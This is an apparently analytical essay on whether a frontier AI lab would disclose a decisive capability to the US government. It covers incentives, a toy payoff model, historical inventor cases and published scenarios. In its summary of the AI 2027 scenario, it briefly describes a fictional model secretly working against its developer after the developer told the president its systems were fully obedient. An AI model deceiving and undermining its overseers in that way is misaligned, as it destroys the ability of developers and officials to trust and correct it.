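If a foreign state stole the model weights, a lab could lose its lead overnight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff, let alone a capable state. Labs have improved their security since then, but their models have also become more valuable to thieves. Intelligence agencies can warn a lab about foreign operations it would never detect itself, but they probably can't help much unless they know which model is so valuable.

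A lab might also need more electricity and chips than it could get alone. Belfield estimated that the largest training run in 2030 could require 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Public opposition to data centres could make it harder to find sites and power, but a government could speed up permits or provide land. The government also influences who gets advanced chips. Belfield proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be able to accumulate enough chips for frontier training, so a lab would have to tell the government in order to keep competing.

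Antitrust law gives labs another reason to talk to officials. If labs agreed to pause together, regulators might treat the agreement to restrict output as collusion. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also identifies risks in price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop labs from cooperating. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to work together. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows.

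Protection from liability is less certain. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some lawsuits over defective designs if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned officials of any dangers it knew about that they didn't. This rule gives suppliers a reason to warn officials, but it may not cover a general-purpose AI model. A warning would also create a record of what the lab knew, which victims could use against the lab in court.

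The government could restrain the lab's rivals as well. In one version of Bostrom's proposal, the government helps a single company stay ahead by limiting its competitors' access to chips and waiving antitrust rules so that the company can buy those competitors. But a lab can't count on this treatment, because the Pentagon wants several AI suppliers. Officials might decide that a decisive capability is too important to leave with one company and help a second lab catch up.

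Finally, a lab that comes forward can probably get better terms than one that officials catch hiding its capability. It can propose who sees the model, where the weights are kept and what happens to its shareholders. If officials discover the capability themselves, they have less reason to trust the lab's promises and may start with a legal order.

Sam Altman's offer of shares may be an attempt to secure good terms early. Ma, citing the news site NOTUS, writes that Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders published his plan. The idea therefore can't have been only a response to Sanders. Moon (2026) writes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman wanted the other leading labs to give up shares too, so that OpenAI would not fall behind them by giving up its own. Anthropic had not discussed government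 ownership with the administration as of July, according to a source cited by CoinGape.

Investors might even welcome a government stake. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that Intel's value increased fivefold in the months after the government bought shares in the company. But Intel was struggling, so its investors had more to gain from state support than a leading AI lab's would. Dolan also mentions the risk that state ownership could deter private capital and politicize how the company is run.

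### A simple model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers can show how these incentives combine, but not how likely any real lab is to tell the government. Suppose a lab is close to a decisive capability and values finishing the project with full control at 1. It can tell the government now or continue in secret.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Share of the value the lab keeps if it tells | 0.6 |
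| g | Chance that the project fails with the government involved | 0.1 |
| a | Chance that the project fails if the lab works alone | 0.3 |
| t | Share the lab keeps if the state finds out first | 0.2 |
| d | Chance that the state finds out first | The lab's own estimate |

If the lab tells, it can expect s(1 − g), which is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If it waits and nobody finds out, it can expect 1 − a, or 0.7. If it waits and the state does find out, it can expect only t(1 − g), or 0.18. Telling therefore pays when:

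s(1 − g) > (1 − d)(1 − a) + d·t(1 − g)

With the starting values, telling pays once d passes about 31 per cent. If the lab distrusts officials so much that it expects to keep only 0.4, the figure rises to about 65 per cent. Some other changes have large effects too:

| Change from the starting values | Telling pays once d passes |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| The lab distrusts officials (s = 0.4) | 65% |
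| The lab is much safer working alone (a = 0.1) | 50% |
| Officials are less helpful (g = 0.3) | 50% |
| Officials are lenient after discovery (t = 0.4) | 47% |
| Officials take everything after discovery (t = 0) | 23% |
| Officials take everything after discovery and are also harsh on labs that tell (t = 0, s = 0.4) | 49% |

The last two rows suggest that a government can encourage labs to come forward by punishing secrecy, but only if it gives better treatment to those that do. If it is harsh on all labs, they have more reason to hide.

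The share a lab expects to keep, s, depends mostly on trust and on how much it offers. Written terms would raise s. A lab could also estimate s more easily if it knew which capabilities the government would insist on controlling alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists this as an open research question.

A lab is more likely to fail alone if its security is weak, its models are unreliable, it is short of money or its competitors are close behind. Government help can lower the chance of failure by stopping thieves, but slow decisions or leaks from agencies would raise it. If a lab thought it had more than a 46 per cent chance of failing alone, it would be better off telling the government, even if it was certain that nobody would otherwise find out.

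What a lab keeps after discovery, t, may be more than zero even if the government takes over the lab. The US government took over the country's telephone and telegraph lines in June 1918 and returned them to private control in July 1919, according to Fortune (2026). A lab could hope to be returned too, but by then it would probably have shared its secrets and lost its lead.

The chance of discovery, d, depends on how many people know and how long they have to keep quiet. Data centres are large and visible, but officials can't tell from the outside what a model can do. They could learn this from employees, suppliers or investors. The Fable 5 case shows that even an investor with a lot to lose might inform officials. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter,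 yet Amazon took its findings about the model to the White House. That model was already on sale, however, and Amazon would have had more trouble testing one that Anthropic kept internal.

The risk of discovery grows the longer a lab keeps its secret. If the state has a 3 per cent chance of finding out each month, d reaches about 31 per cent after a year, close to the starting threshold. It would take almost three years to reach the distrustful lab's threshold of 65 per cent. If automated AI research let the lab finish in six months, d would be only about 17 per cent. Faster progress would therefore make secrecy more attractive and leave the government less time to prepare.

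### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a lab cares only about its own share, so a failure deprives it only of the value it would have gained. But a failed project could also harm millions of people. If the lab's leaders consider a failure as bad as success is good, and count it as −1, telling is worth 0.44 and undiscovered waiting 0.40, so telling is better even with no chance of discovery. This concern matters less if the leaders distrust officials. With s at 0.4, telling would still be better only if d exceeded about 44 per cent.

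Leaders could also keep quiet for moral reasons. If they believed the president would use the capability to end free elections, they would see the government's success as a disaster too.

The model also treats the lab as a single decision-maker, but in practice a few founders, directors and executives might disagree. If one of them was determined to go to the government, the others would have to assume that d was close to 1, and they would do better to approach it officially first. A divided leadership may therefore be more likely to tell the government, unless the majority can remove the dissenter or keep that person from learning about the AI system.

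Partial disclosure is the most important omission, because a lab can choose among several levels of involvement.

### Why informing is often the cheapest course

A lab that only informs the government might keep much more of the value than one that hands over control. Suppose it keeps 0.8 but gets less protection in return, which raises its chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.2. Informing is then worth 0.64. If the consequences of discovery stay the same, informing is better than secrecy once d passes about 12 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for handing over control.

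A lab gives up little at first by informing the government. It keeps its staff, weights and customers, and can stop sharing details if officials misuse them. It also gets some protection against the charge that it hid a danger. Bostrom describes one version of this, in which an AGI company voluntarily meets regularly with a government task force of technical experts and senior officials. Congressional leaders and the president might attend when the stakes were high. He also considers closer arrangements, such as placing government representatives inside the company or creating an oversight board.

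Disclosing in stages would let the lab see how officials react before telling them more. It could first describe its progress in general terms, then let a small technical team test the model, and discuss a veto or a handover only if those steps went well.

This approach depends on the government accepting partial disclosure. If the lab expects that informing the government would quickly lead to a takeover, then s is really the share it would keep after the takeover. A lab could also describe its progress so vaguely that officials felt informed without understanding anything. It would then get credit for openness while giving the government little chance to act.

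### When several labs are close together

The disclosure model includes rivals only as one reason a lab might fail. In their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the race itself. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI works safely, so caution of 0.4 means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

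The teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, if the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a caution of at most 0.4 and still win. If it chose 0.6, the second team could win with a caution just below 0.4. Winning this way would give the second team a value of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be as careful as possible and still win.

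A government could require a minimum level of caution from every team. The second team could then no longer win by taking dangerous shortcuts, so the leader could be more careful. This gives a lab with a small lead a stronger reason to bring in the government than a lab with a large lead has.

The danger also depends on whether rivals hear the news. Felstead cites the paper for its finding that enmity "can increase the danger of an AI-disaster". The paper also found that information about one another's skill can increase the danger, because teams that know the race is close take more risks. A confidential briefing might therefore be safer than a public announcement, provided officials kept the secret. Officials who wanted to speed up the second lab might share the news with it instead.

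In the disclosure model, close competition can make telling the government more or less attractive. If rivals raise a lab's chance of failing alone to 0.5, telling is the better choice even with no chance of discovery, because its expected payoff is 0.54, compared with 0.5 for staying silent. But if the government slows only the lab that speaks up, that lab's chance of failure with the government involved might rise to 0.3. Telling is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 22 per cent. Labs therefore have good reason to want to know whether officials will also restrain their competitors before they disclose anything.

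### How ownership changes the choice

The same incentives affect labs differently depending on who owns them and who can make the decision. Some labs fit more than one type.

| Type of lab | Example | Reasons to tell | Reasons to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Anthropic, since November 2026 | Many people see its accounts, and it must not mislead investors | Bad news can quickly reduce its share price |
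| Lab inside a large firm | Google DeepMind | The parent can afford a delay and has other businesses officials could punish | The parent may want to protect those businesses from closer scrutiny |
| Founder-controlled lab | Meta | One person can decide quickly | The same person can keep the secret within a small group |
| Lab with a public-benefit structure | OpenAI, Anthropic | Directors can put the mission ahead of some profit | They may think the mission requires keeping AI away from the state |

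A listed company has to describe its risks to investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its positions on safety could lead to political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Such general warnings satisfy lawyers without revealing what any particular model can do. Still, an executive who knew about a decisive capability could not legally trade shares on that knowledge, and a false public statement about it could lead to lawsuits. Lawyers and auditors might therefore learn of a breakthrough earlier than they would at a private company.

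Google DeepMind probably has less reason to worry about a few months' lost revenue, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. But the government could also threaten more of Alphabet's interests. The Justice Department has won antitrust cases against Google over search and advertising, so the company could lose favourable treatment elsewhere if it hid a decisive capability. Alphabet's executives and lawyers would also have to be involved in the decision, so more people would know about the capability.

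Founder-controlled labs are harder to predict. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't outvote him. Elon Musk has similar influence over xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the US government, so Musk has contracts to protect and ready access to officials. But at both companies, the decision depends largely on one man's guesses about s and d, and his relationship with the president could change those guesses quickly.

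A public-benefit structure gives a lab's directors legal room to tell the government about its capabilities, even at a cost to shareholders. Some investors may value Anthropic's shares less for that reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The difference from an ordinary company is limited, however, because US law already gives corporate boards considerable freedom to consider more than immediate profit, as Bostrom notes.

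Who holds power inside the company probably matters more than its legal form. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust would take control only once enough founders had left. If Anthropic reached a decisive capability in the next few years, its founders would probably decide whether to tell the government, and the trust could not force them to.

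## Earlier inventors who took powerful technology to governments

Physicists, bicycle makers, mathematicians and a rocket company have all had technology that their governments might have wanted but did not yet understand, as the founders of AI labs do now. Only some of them went to the government willingly.

### Szilard and the atomic bomb

In 1934, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, years before anyone knew how to start one. He asked the authorities to keep it secret, mainly to get their attention. The War Office let him explain it in person in September 1935. Eleven days later, Coombes (1935), its director of artillery, replied that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". Britain did keep the patent secret from 1936, but no official funded the research. This caution was reasonable, because Szilard could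 not name an element that would work.

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent radium, and in March 1939 he and a colleague at Columbia University showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which might split more uranium. His memoir in *The Intellectual Migration* describes what followed. The physicist Eugene Wigner said the matter was too serious for them to handle alone and that they had to inform the government. Enrico Fermi, who had done similar experiments, explained the work to a Navy committee. Nothing came of the meeting, though a Navy adviser telephoned another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. When Szilard asked the Navy for money in July, it said it could hardly fund such research but would like to hear about any results.

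Szilard then went to Albert Einstein. They first planned to warn Belgium not to sell Germany uranium from the Congo, but the economist Alexander Sachs offered to take a letter to President Roosevelt. Einstein signed it on 2 August. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. The president set up a committee on uranium, which met ten days later.

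Szilard wanted the government's "blessing" from this committee to help him raise funds from private foundations. He did not intend to ask it for money. Five days before the meeting, he had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, but its research director said he could not gamble with the stockholders' money. At the meeting, the Army's representative, a colonel, asked how much the scientists needed, then lectured them that wars are won by morale, not weapons. Wigner replied that, in that case, perhaps the Army's budget could be cut. The colonel told them they could have their $2,000. The committee eventually provided $6,000.

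For months afterwards, Szilard heard nothing. He writes that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. In February 1940, he put pressure on the government by sending a journal a paper on how to build a working reactor. Einstein let the White House know that the paper would be published unless someone delayed it. The committee met again and asked Szilard to delay publication.

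As officials became more interested, they became warier of the people who had told them. In June 1940, the committee's chairman dissolved a new group of scientific advisers at its first meeting. He feared that Congress would investigate if the project failed and the advisers turned out not to be long-standing American citizens. Szilard says this stopped the work for six months. The Department of Energy's *Early Uranium Research* adds that Vannevar Bush, who took charge of the programme in June, barred foreign-born scientists from the committee for security reasons. In November, Columbia received a $40,000 contract and put Szilard on its payroll.

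The push to build a bomb came from Britain. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, Bush saw a draft report in July 1941 by Britain's MAUD committee, which estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt in October. The president gave his tentative approval on 19 January 1942, when the United States was already at war and almost two and a half years after Einstein signed the letter.

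Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it vital. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without it, because the early committee paid only for small experiments and did not circulate the British report. The slow funding supports his view, although he grants that the committee may have kept some scientists from moving to other war work.

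Szilard also lost any say over the result. He had started by asking for the government's approval, and within three years it controlled the whole project. He later petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, partly because he feared an arms race, but the government used it anyway.

### The Wright brothers' offers

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, flew a full circle in September 1904, nine months after their first powered flight. John Capper, a British officer, visited them soon afterwards, saw photographs of the flights and invited them to make the British government an offer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* reports that the brothers wanted to give their own country the first chance.

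On 18 January 1905, the Wright brothers wrote to their congressman offering the government two options. It could buy finished aircraft at a contract price, or it could buy everything they had learned, with a licence to their patents, and build its own. The second option, they wrote, would put the government "in a position to operate on its own account" (letter reproduced by Dayton History Books).

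The congressman was away, and his staff forwarded the Wright brothers' letter to the Army without a cover note. Officials treated it as a crank letter, according to *The First Airplane Offer* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, and replied that the machine did not seem to have reached the stage of practical operation. They had already spent $50,000 on another inventor's failed aeroplane. The Army turned the brothers down three times before the end of 1905, according to Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, an online history of their work.

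The brothers took this calmly and looked for buyers abroad. "They are the judges," Wilbur wrote of the American officials to his friend Octave Chanute, an engineer (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He had already offered the aircraft to London in March. Chanute warned him that the British would probably want the brothers to enter government service, insist on absolute secrecy and forbid them to take out patents (Chanute 1905, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). In December, a private French syndicate signed a contract to buy an aircraft as a gift to its government, which was quarrelling with Germany over Morocco. But neither France nor any other government acquired one in the next two years.

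The American position changed in late 1907, after President Theodore Roosevelt took a personal interest. Wilbur met Army officers in Washington and asked for $25,000. On 23 December, the Army invited bids for a flying machine, and in February 1908 it gave the Wrights a contract, three years after their first letter. It paid the $25,000 plus a $5,000 bonus for speed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Specification No. 486*. The deal was not exclusive, and in April 1908 the brothers wrote to offer the War Office in London the same kind of machine (National Archives' *Wright Brothers 1908*).

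### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In the 1970s, the government approached cryptographers, rather than the other way around. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long dominated the field when researchers at IBM, Stanford and MIT began to design codes for civilian computers.

According to the scholar Jay Stowsky, quoted in Gizmodo, IBM made a deal with the NSA that let the company develop an encryption standard for commercial use. In return, the NSA could review IBM's publications in advance and limit the length of the keys. Shorter keys are easier to break, so the deal gave the agency some control over how secure the product would be.

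The university researchers wanted to publish. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, and warned that their papers might break laws on arms trafficking and secrecy. He gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. The agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The IEEE held its planned symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that their universities would give them legal backing, and the government took no action.

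The NSA next asked Congress for a law to limit such publications and did not get one. According to The Encryption Compendium, a collection of summaries on encryption policy, the agency settled for a system in which researchers could voluntarily send it their papers before publication. This gave officials early notice of new methods but no veto. Researchers still faced some pressure. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the government could treat a talk at an American conference as an export if foreigners might hear it.

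The voluntary review of AI models that Trump ordered in June 2026 resembles this settlement in that officials asked for early access they could not or would not make compulsory. But the NSA knew what to ask for because a cryptographer who wanted to publish had to write a paper, while a lab that uses a model internally has nothing comparable to submit.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also runs Starlink, which provides internet access by satellite. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX supplied Starlink terminals, and Ukrainian troops used them to communicate on the battlefield.

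That September, Ukraine asked Musk for Starlink support for an attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol in Crimea. He refused because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. He was not under a military contract at the time, as PBS points out, so he broke no agreement with the Pentagon.

SpaceX was also asking the Pentagon to take over the cost. In October, Musk threatened to stop paying for the service, which he said had already cost the company $80 million. The Pentagon confirmed that it was in talks with SpaceX, and Musk backed down a day after his threat (Barton, 2022, *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine*). "The hell with it," he wrote, adding that SpaceX would go on paying (Fortune, 2023). In June 2023, about nine months after SpaceX's request, the Pentagon announced a contract worth $23 million (Espreso, *Pentagon discloses $23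 million SpaceX contract for Starlink in Ukraine*), much less than the $100 million that Musk had said the service would cost in 2022 alone.

The dispute led Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall to say that future contracts of this kind should state explicitly that the military might use the product in war, according to Fortune. Senators also began to look into Musk's "outsized role" (Dennis and Tiron (2023), in *Elon Musk's Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny*).

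Of the four, SpaceX is the most like a frontier lab, because it owned a working system, Starlink, for which the Pentagon had no equal substitute. The Pentagon bargained with SpaceX and paid. In 2026, by contrast, it threatened to compel Anthropic, whose model Claude it could replace within months. This is some evidence, though not strong, that a lab with a unique capability could negotiate from strength. A different administration was in office, and a decisive capability might threaten someone's control of the United States, which Starlink did not.

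### What drew inventors to the state

| | Szilard | The Wrights | University cryptographers | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for state money | Small at first, then total | They needed a buyer | Some had research grants | It wanted the Pentagon to cover its costs |
| Feared enemy | Nazi Germany | None that they stressed | Foreign states, but mainly the NSA's worry | Russia, whose nuclear response Musk feared |
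| Civilian market | None yet | Almost none in 1905 | Growing, as businesses used computers | Large |
| Trust in officials | Enough to go to them repeatedly | Enough to offer them the first chance | Low | Musk kept the decision about Crimea for himself |
| Who made the first move | Szilard's group | The Wrights | The NSA | SpaceX, over the bill |
| Time to an agreement | 15 months from Einstein's letter to the Columbia contract | Three years | Several years | About nine months |

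The need for money best explains which inventors approached the government. Szilard, the Wrights and SpaceX did so when they wanted it to pay for something, while the cryptographers, who could work and publish without the NSA's money, did not. Altman's approach to intelligence officials in 2017 fits this pattern, since he was also looking for funds.

Fear of an enemy made Szilard's group more willing to inform the government and to keep quiet in public. It had the same effect on German scientists. In 1939, the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote unprompted to the German War Office that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have "an unsurpassable advantage", which is close to a modern definition of decisive capability. But fear can also keep a firm away from the military, as it did when Musk thought that helping Ukraine attack Crimea might start a nuclear war.

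Inventors with a civilian market could choose whether to go to the government. The Wrights had few possible customers except armies, so they kept writing to officials who ignored them. The cryptographers and SpaceX could reach the public or paying customers directly, as frontier labs can.

Inventors' trust in the government seems to affect what they hand over more than whether they make contact. Wigner barely knew how the government worked, but he insisted on informing it. The cryptographers distrusted the NSA, yet they were willing to accept some form of review as long as they could still publish.

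These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often inventors go to the government. Inventors who stayed silent are harder to find because archives hold no letters from them to officials. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to collect early efforts to reduce new dangers, and its list includes Szilard's patent. Such a list is also more likely to include people who acted than people who noticed a danger and did nothing. Szilard's story is also weaker evidence because much of it relies on what he remembered two decades later.

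### Why Szilard needed the state and a lab may not

Szilard could do the first experiment with a borrowed $2,000, but a bomb required factories. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the project's cost of about $1.9 billion, or $30 billion in 2012 prices. About 80 per cent went to plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr said that the Americans had turned the whole country into a factory. Even Bush had badly underestimated the cost, at $400 million.

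No company would have paid for the plants, because they relied on physics that nobody had tested at that scale and their main product had only one possible buyer. Szilard could have withheld his calculations if he had distrusted Roosevelt, but he could not have built the weapon without the government.

A frontier lab has already raised the money, so it does not have to persuade a committee to fund the last and most dangerous step. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing in the years ahead, many times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Investors and customers pay because the same data centres that might produce a decisive capability also run products that people buy today.

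Szilard also had less to gain from secrecy than an AI lab would. Any good physicist could repeat his experiment, and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot published similar results within weeks despite Szilard's pleas. If Szilard had said nothing, the Germans might still have found the same answer. A lab with a lead in automated research might keep its methods secret for longer, at least until someone stole or rediscovered them.

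A lab may still need the state for electricity, chips or protection from foreign spies. Unlike Szilard, who had to explain the bomb even to get graphite, the lab can ask for these without revealing exactly what its best model can do.

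## What scenarios, exercises and forecasts expect a lab to do

Unlike the earlier inventors, a lab with automated AI research would have a technology that could improve itself while the lab waited for officials to answer. Since 2024, former lab employees and policy researchers have written several scenarios about such a lab. In most of them, the lab tells someone in the government. The scenarios differ on whom it tells and whether it could refuse what officials asked for next.

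### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to be slow until something frightens them, such as an AI that hacks critical systems or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs. They would then act all at once, as they did in March 2020, when the country shut down over Covid and Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. The main research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure site.

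Aschenbrenner writes very little in this forecast about the labs' own decision. He predicts that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and compares the merger to the safety commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023. He compares the labs' resulting relationship with the government to the one that Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon.

In both comparisons, a company keeps more freedom than it would in a merger. The labs that signed the 2023 commitments kept their model weights and their management. Boeing can decline to bid for a contract, and it also sells civilian aircraft. A lab that had pooled its researchers and weights with its rivals' could not easily take them back. Aschenbrenner calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, which implies that the government would compel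 a lab that refused to merge. The labs would therefore be consenting to the merger he predicts mostly under threat, although they might still bargain over its terms.

A lab has more choice earlier, before officials know how far it has got. Aschenbrenner says little about that period. He expects scientists, executives and officials to reach the same conclusion gradually, so no lab in his account has to decide whether to reveal a secret. That is plausible if progress stays public, but less so if a lab spends the last months working with models that no outsider has seen.

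Aschenbrenner was also trying to influence events. Fortune (2025) compares his aim to that of the diplomat George Kennan, whose "Long Telegram" alerted American leaders to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, but he also argues that start-ups cannot keep superintelligence from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. If he persuades enough officials, he will have helped bring about the government project he predicted.

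*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about the speed and military importance of AI but disputes that a state takeover follows from them. The objection has some force, because a government with a strong motive for a takeover can still lack the staff or time to carry one out.

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and to some extent it did. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model later made the administration reconsider. But the measures that followed in 2026 were a voluntary review, a voluntary accord and one abrupt export-control order, and the leading labs kept competing.

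### State control by degrees

Cheng and Katzke, writing in 2024, expected the state to increase its control gradually. In this approach, sometimes called soft nationalization, officials might start by asking for reports, then add security rules, staff vetting, limits on customers, and seats on a company's board. They would stop when they had enough control over the uses they cared about, such as cyberattacks and weapons. They would not need to own the lab, and taking ownership would be difficult anyway because some labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

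A lab on this path faces a series of requests instead of one large decision, and each request may seem too small to fight over. The events of 2026 look more like this than like Aschenbrenner's sudden project. By the autumn, Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity, OpenAI had let officials approve its first GPT-5.6 customers, and a new federal body was designing an early-warning system. Telling officials about one more capability might then feel routine, unless the lab had noticed that each disclosure led to a new condition.

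Gradual control also takes time. If officials need three to five years to understand the stakes, a lab that automates its research could finish its work before they get past the early steps. But if something convinced them that superintelligence was near, the legal and financial objections to nationalization might quickly matter much less.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario set in 2027, shows how a disaster could bring the government in sooner. After a deadly incident, the White House assigns more federal staff to oversee each AGI company. Congress then passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy copies of their frontier model weights for security testing. No lab has volunteered its weights, the most valuable thing it owns, before the law requires it.

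### OpenBrain briefs the White House

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its research on better algorithms, and it decides not to release the model. A few dozen US officials know what Agent-2 can do, as do the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

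In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute, because the executive branch is almost the only actor that could stop it and might be displeased to find out about Agent-2 some other way. The same fear of discovery is the main factor in the model of the lab's choice between telling the government and keeping the work secret.

After the briefing, officials are most interested in hacking. One cabinet official raises nationalization, but others think it premature, and the president's advisers from the technology industry warn him that it would destroy what makes OpenBrain valuable. At first, the president only adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract and leaves the company in charge.

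Then China steals the model weights, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. By May, everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and employees who worry about AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. The measures against spies therefore also remove some of the people most likely to warn officials if the company is wrong about its own model.

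Briefing the government first helps OpenBrain against its rivals. In July, the rivals ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports the company. In August, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

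Britain is left uninformed for months. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release only. The White House waits until August to give its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, useful information and limited access to a newer model, Agent-3. The president is better informed, but he depends on the company's judgment, and regular briefings do not help much if the lab has misunderstood its own system. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient, and a month later its newest model is secretly working against the company.

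Kokotajlo and colleagues present this as one possible future. They consider their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, and OpenBrain makes all its important choices in 2027. They named 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They also wrote the scenario before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic did brief officials on Mythos before announcing it publicly, much as OpenBrain briefs them on Agent-2. But Anthropic was suing the government at about the same time, and a lab on such bad terms could not count on becoming the president's favourite.

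### Kokotajlo's case that leaders would tell only the president's circle

Daniel Kokotajlo explains the thinking behind such briefings in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He estimated that labs typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expects leaders to try to extend that delay for AGI while they use the system to build stronger ones, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and a shutdown. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly to avoid being shut down.

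However, he thinks they would still tell the White House, even if they were acting against everyone else's interests. If they hid the project from the president and an employee reported them, the president might shut it down. If they told the president first and asked him to help keep the technology from China, he would probably see the same employee as a traitor. The White House could also help prevent leaks or discredit an employee who spoke out. Other parts of the government probably could not stop the project without the president's approval, so briefing him would remove most of the danger to it.

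The president would then struggle to supervise the lab. He could not evaluate its safety evidence himself, and he would hesitate to bring in many experts because any of them might leak. A few company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The lab's voluntary disclosure to the government, the first level of involvement, would have made further scrutiny less likely.

The argument depends on the threat from whistleblowers, and some evidence suggests that this threat is weak. A former researcher quoted in *America's Superintelligence Project* said that labs were trying to "crack down" on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. That is one anonymous person's account, in a document that favours closer state involvement. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) imagines a lab whose new system speeds up its research tenfold.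 In this scenario, some employees are worried about national security but do not know whom to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. If employees cannot reach officials, the lab's leaders have less reason to inform the government before an employee does.

The argument also depends on the president being more useful to a lab as an ally than he is dangerous. Since Kokotajlo wrote, the government has threatened one lab with compulsion and tried to cut off much of its business. A lab might now prefer the risk of whistleblowers to the risk of involving the president.

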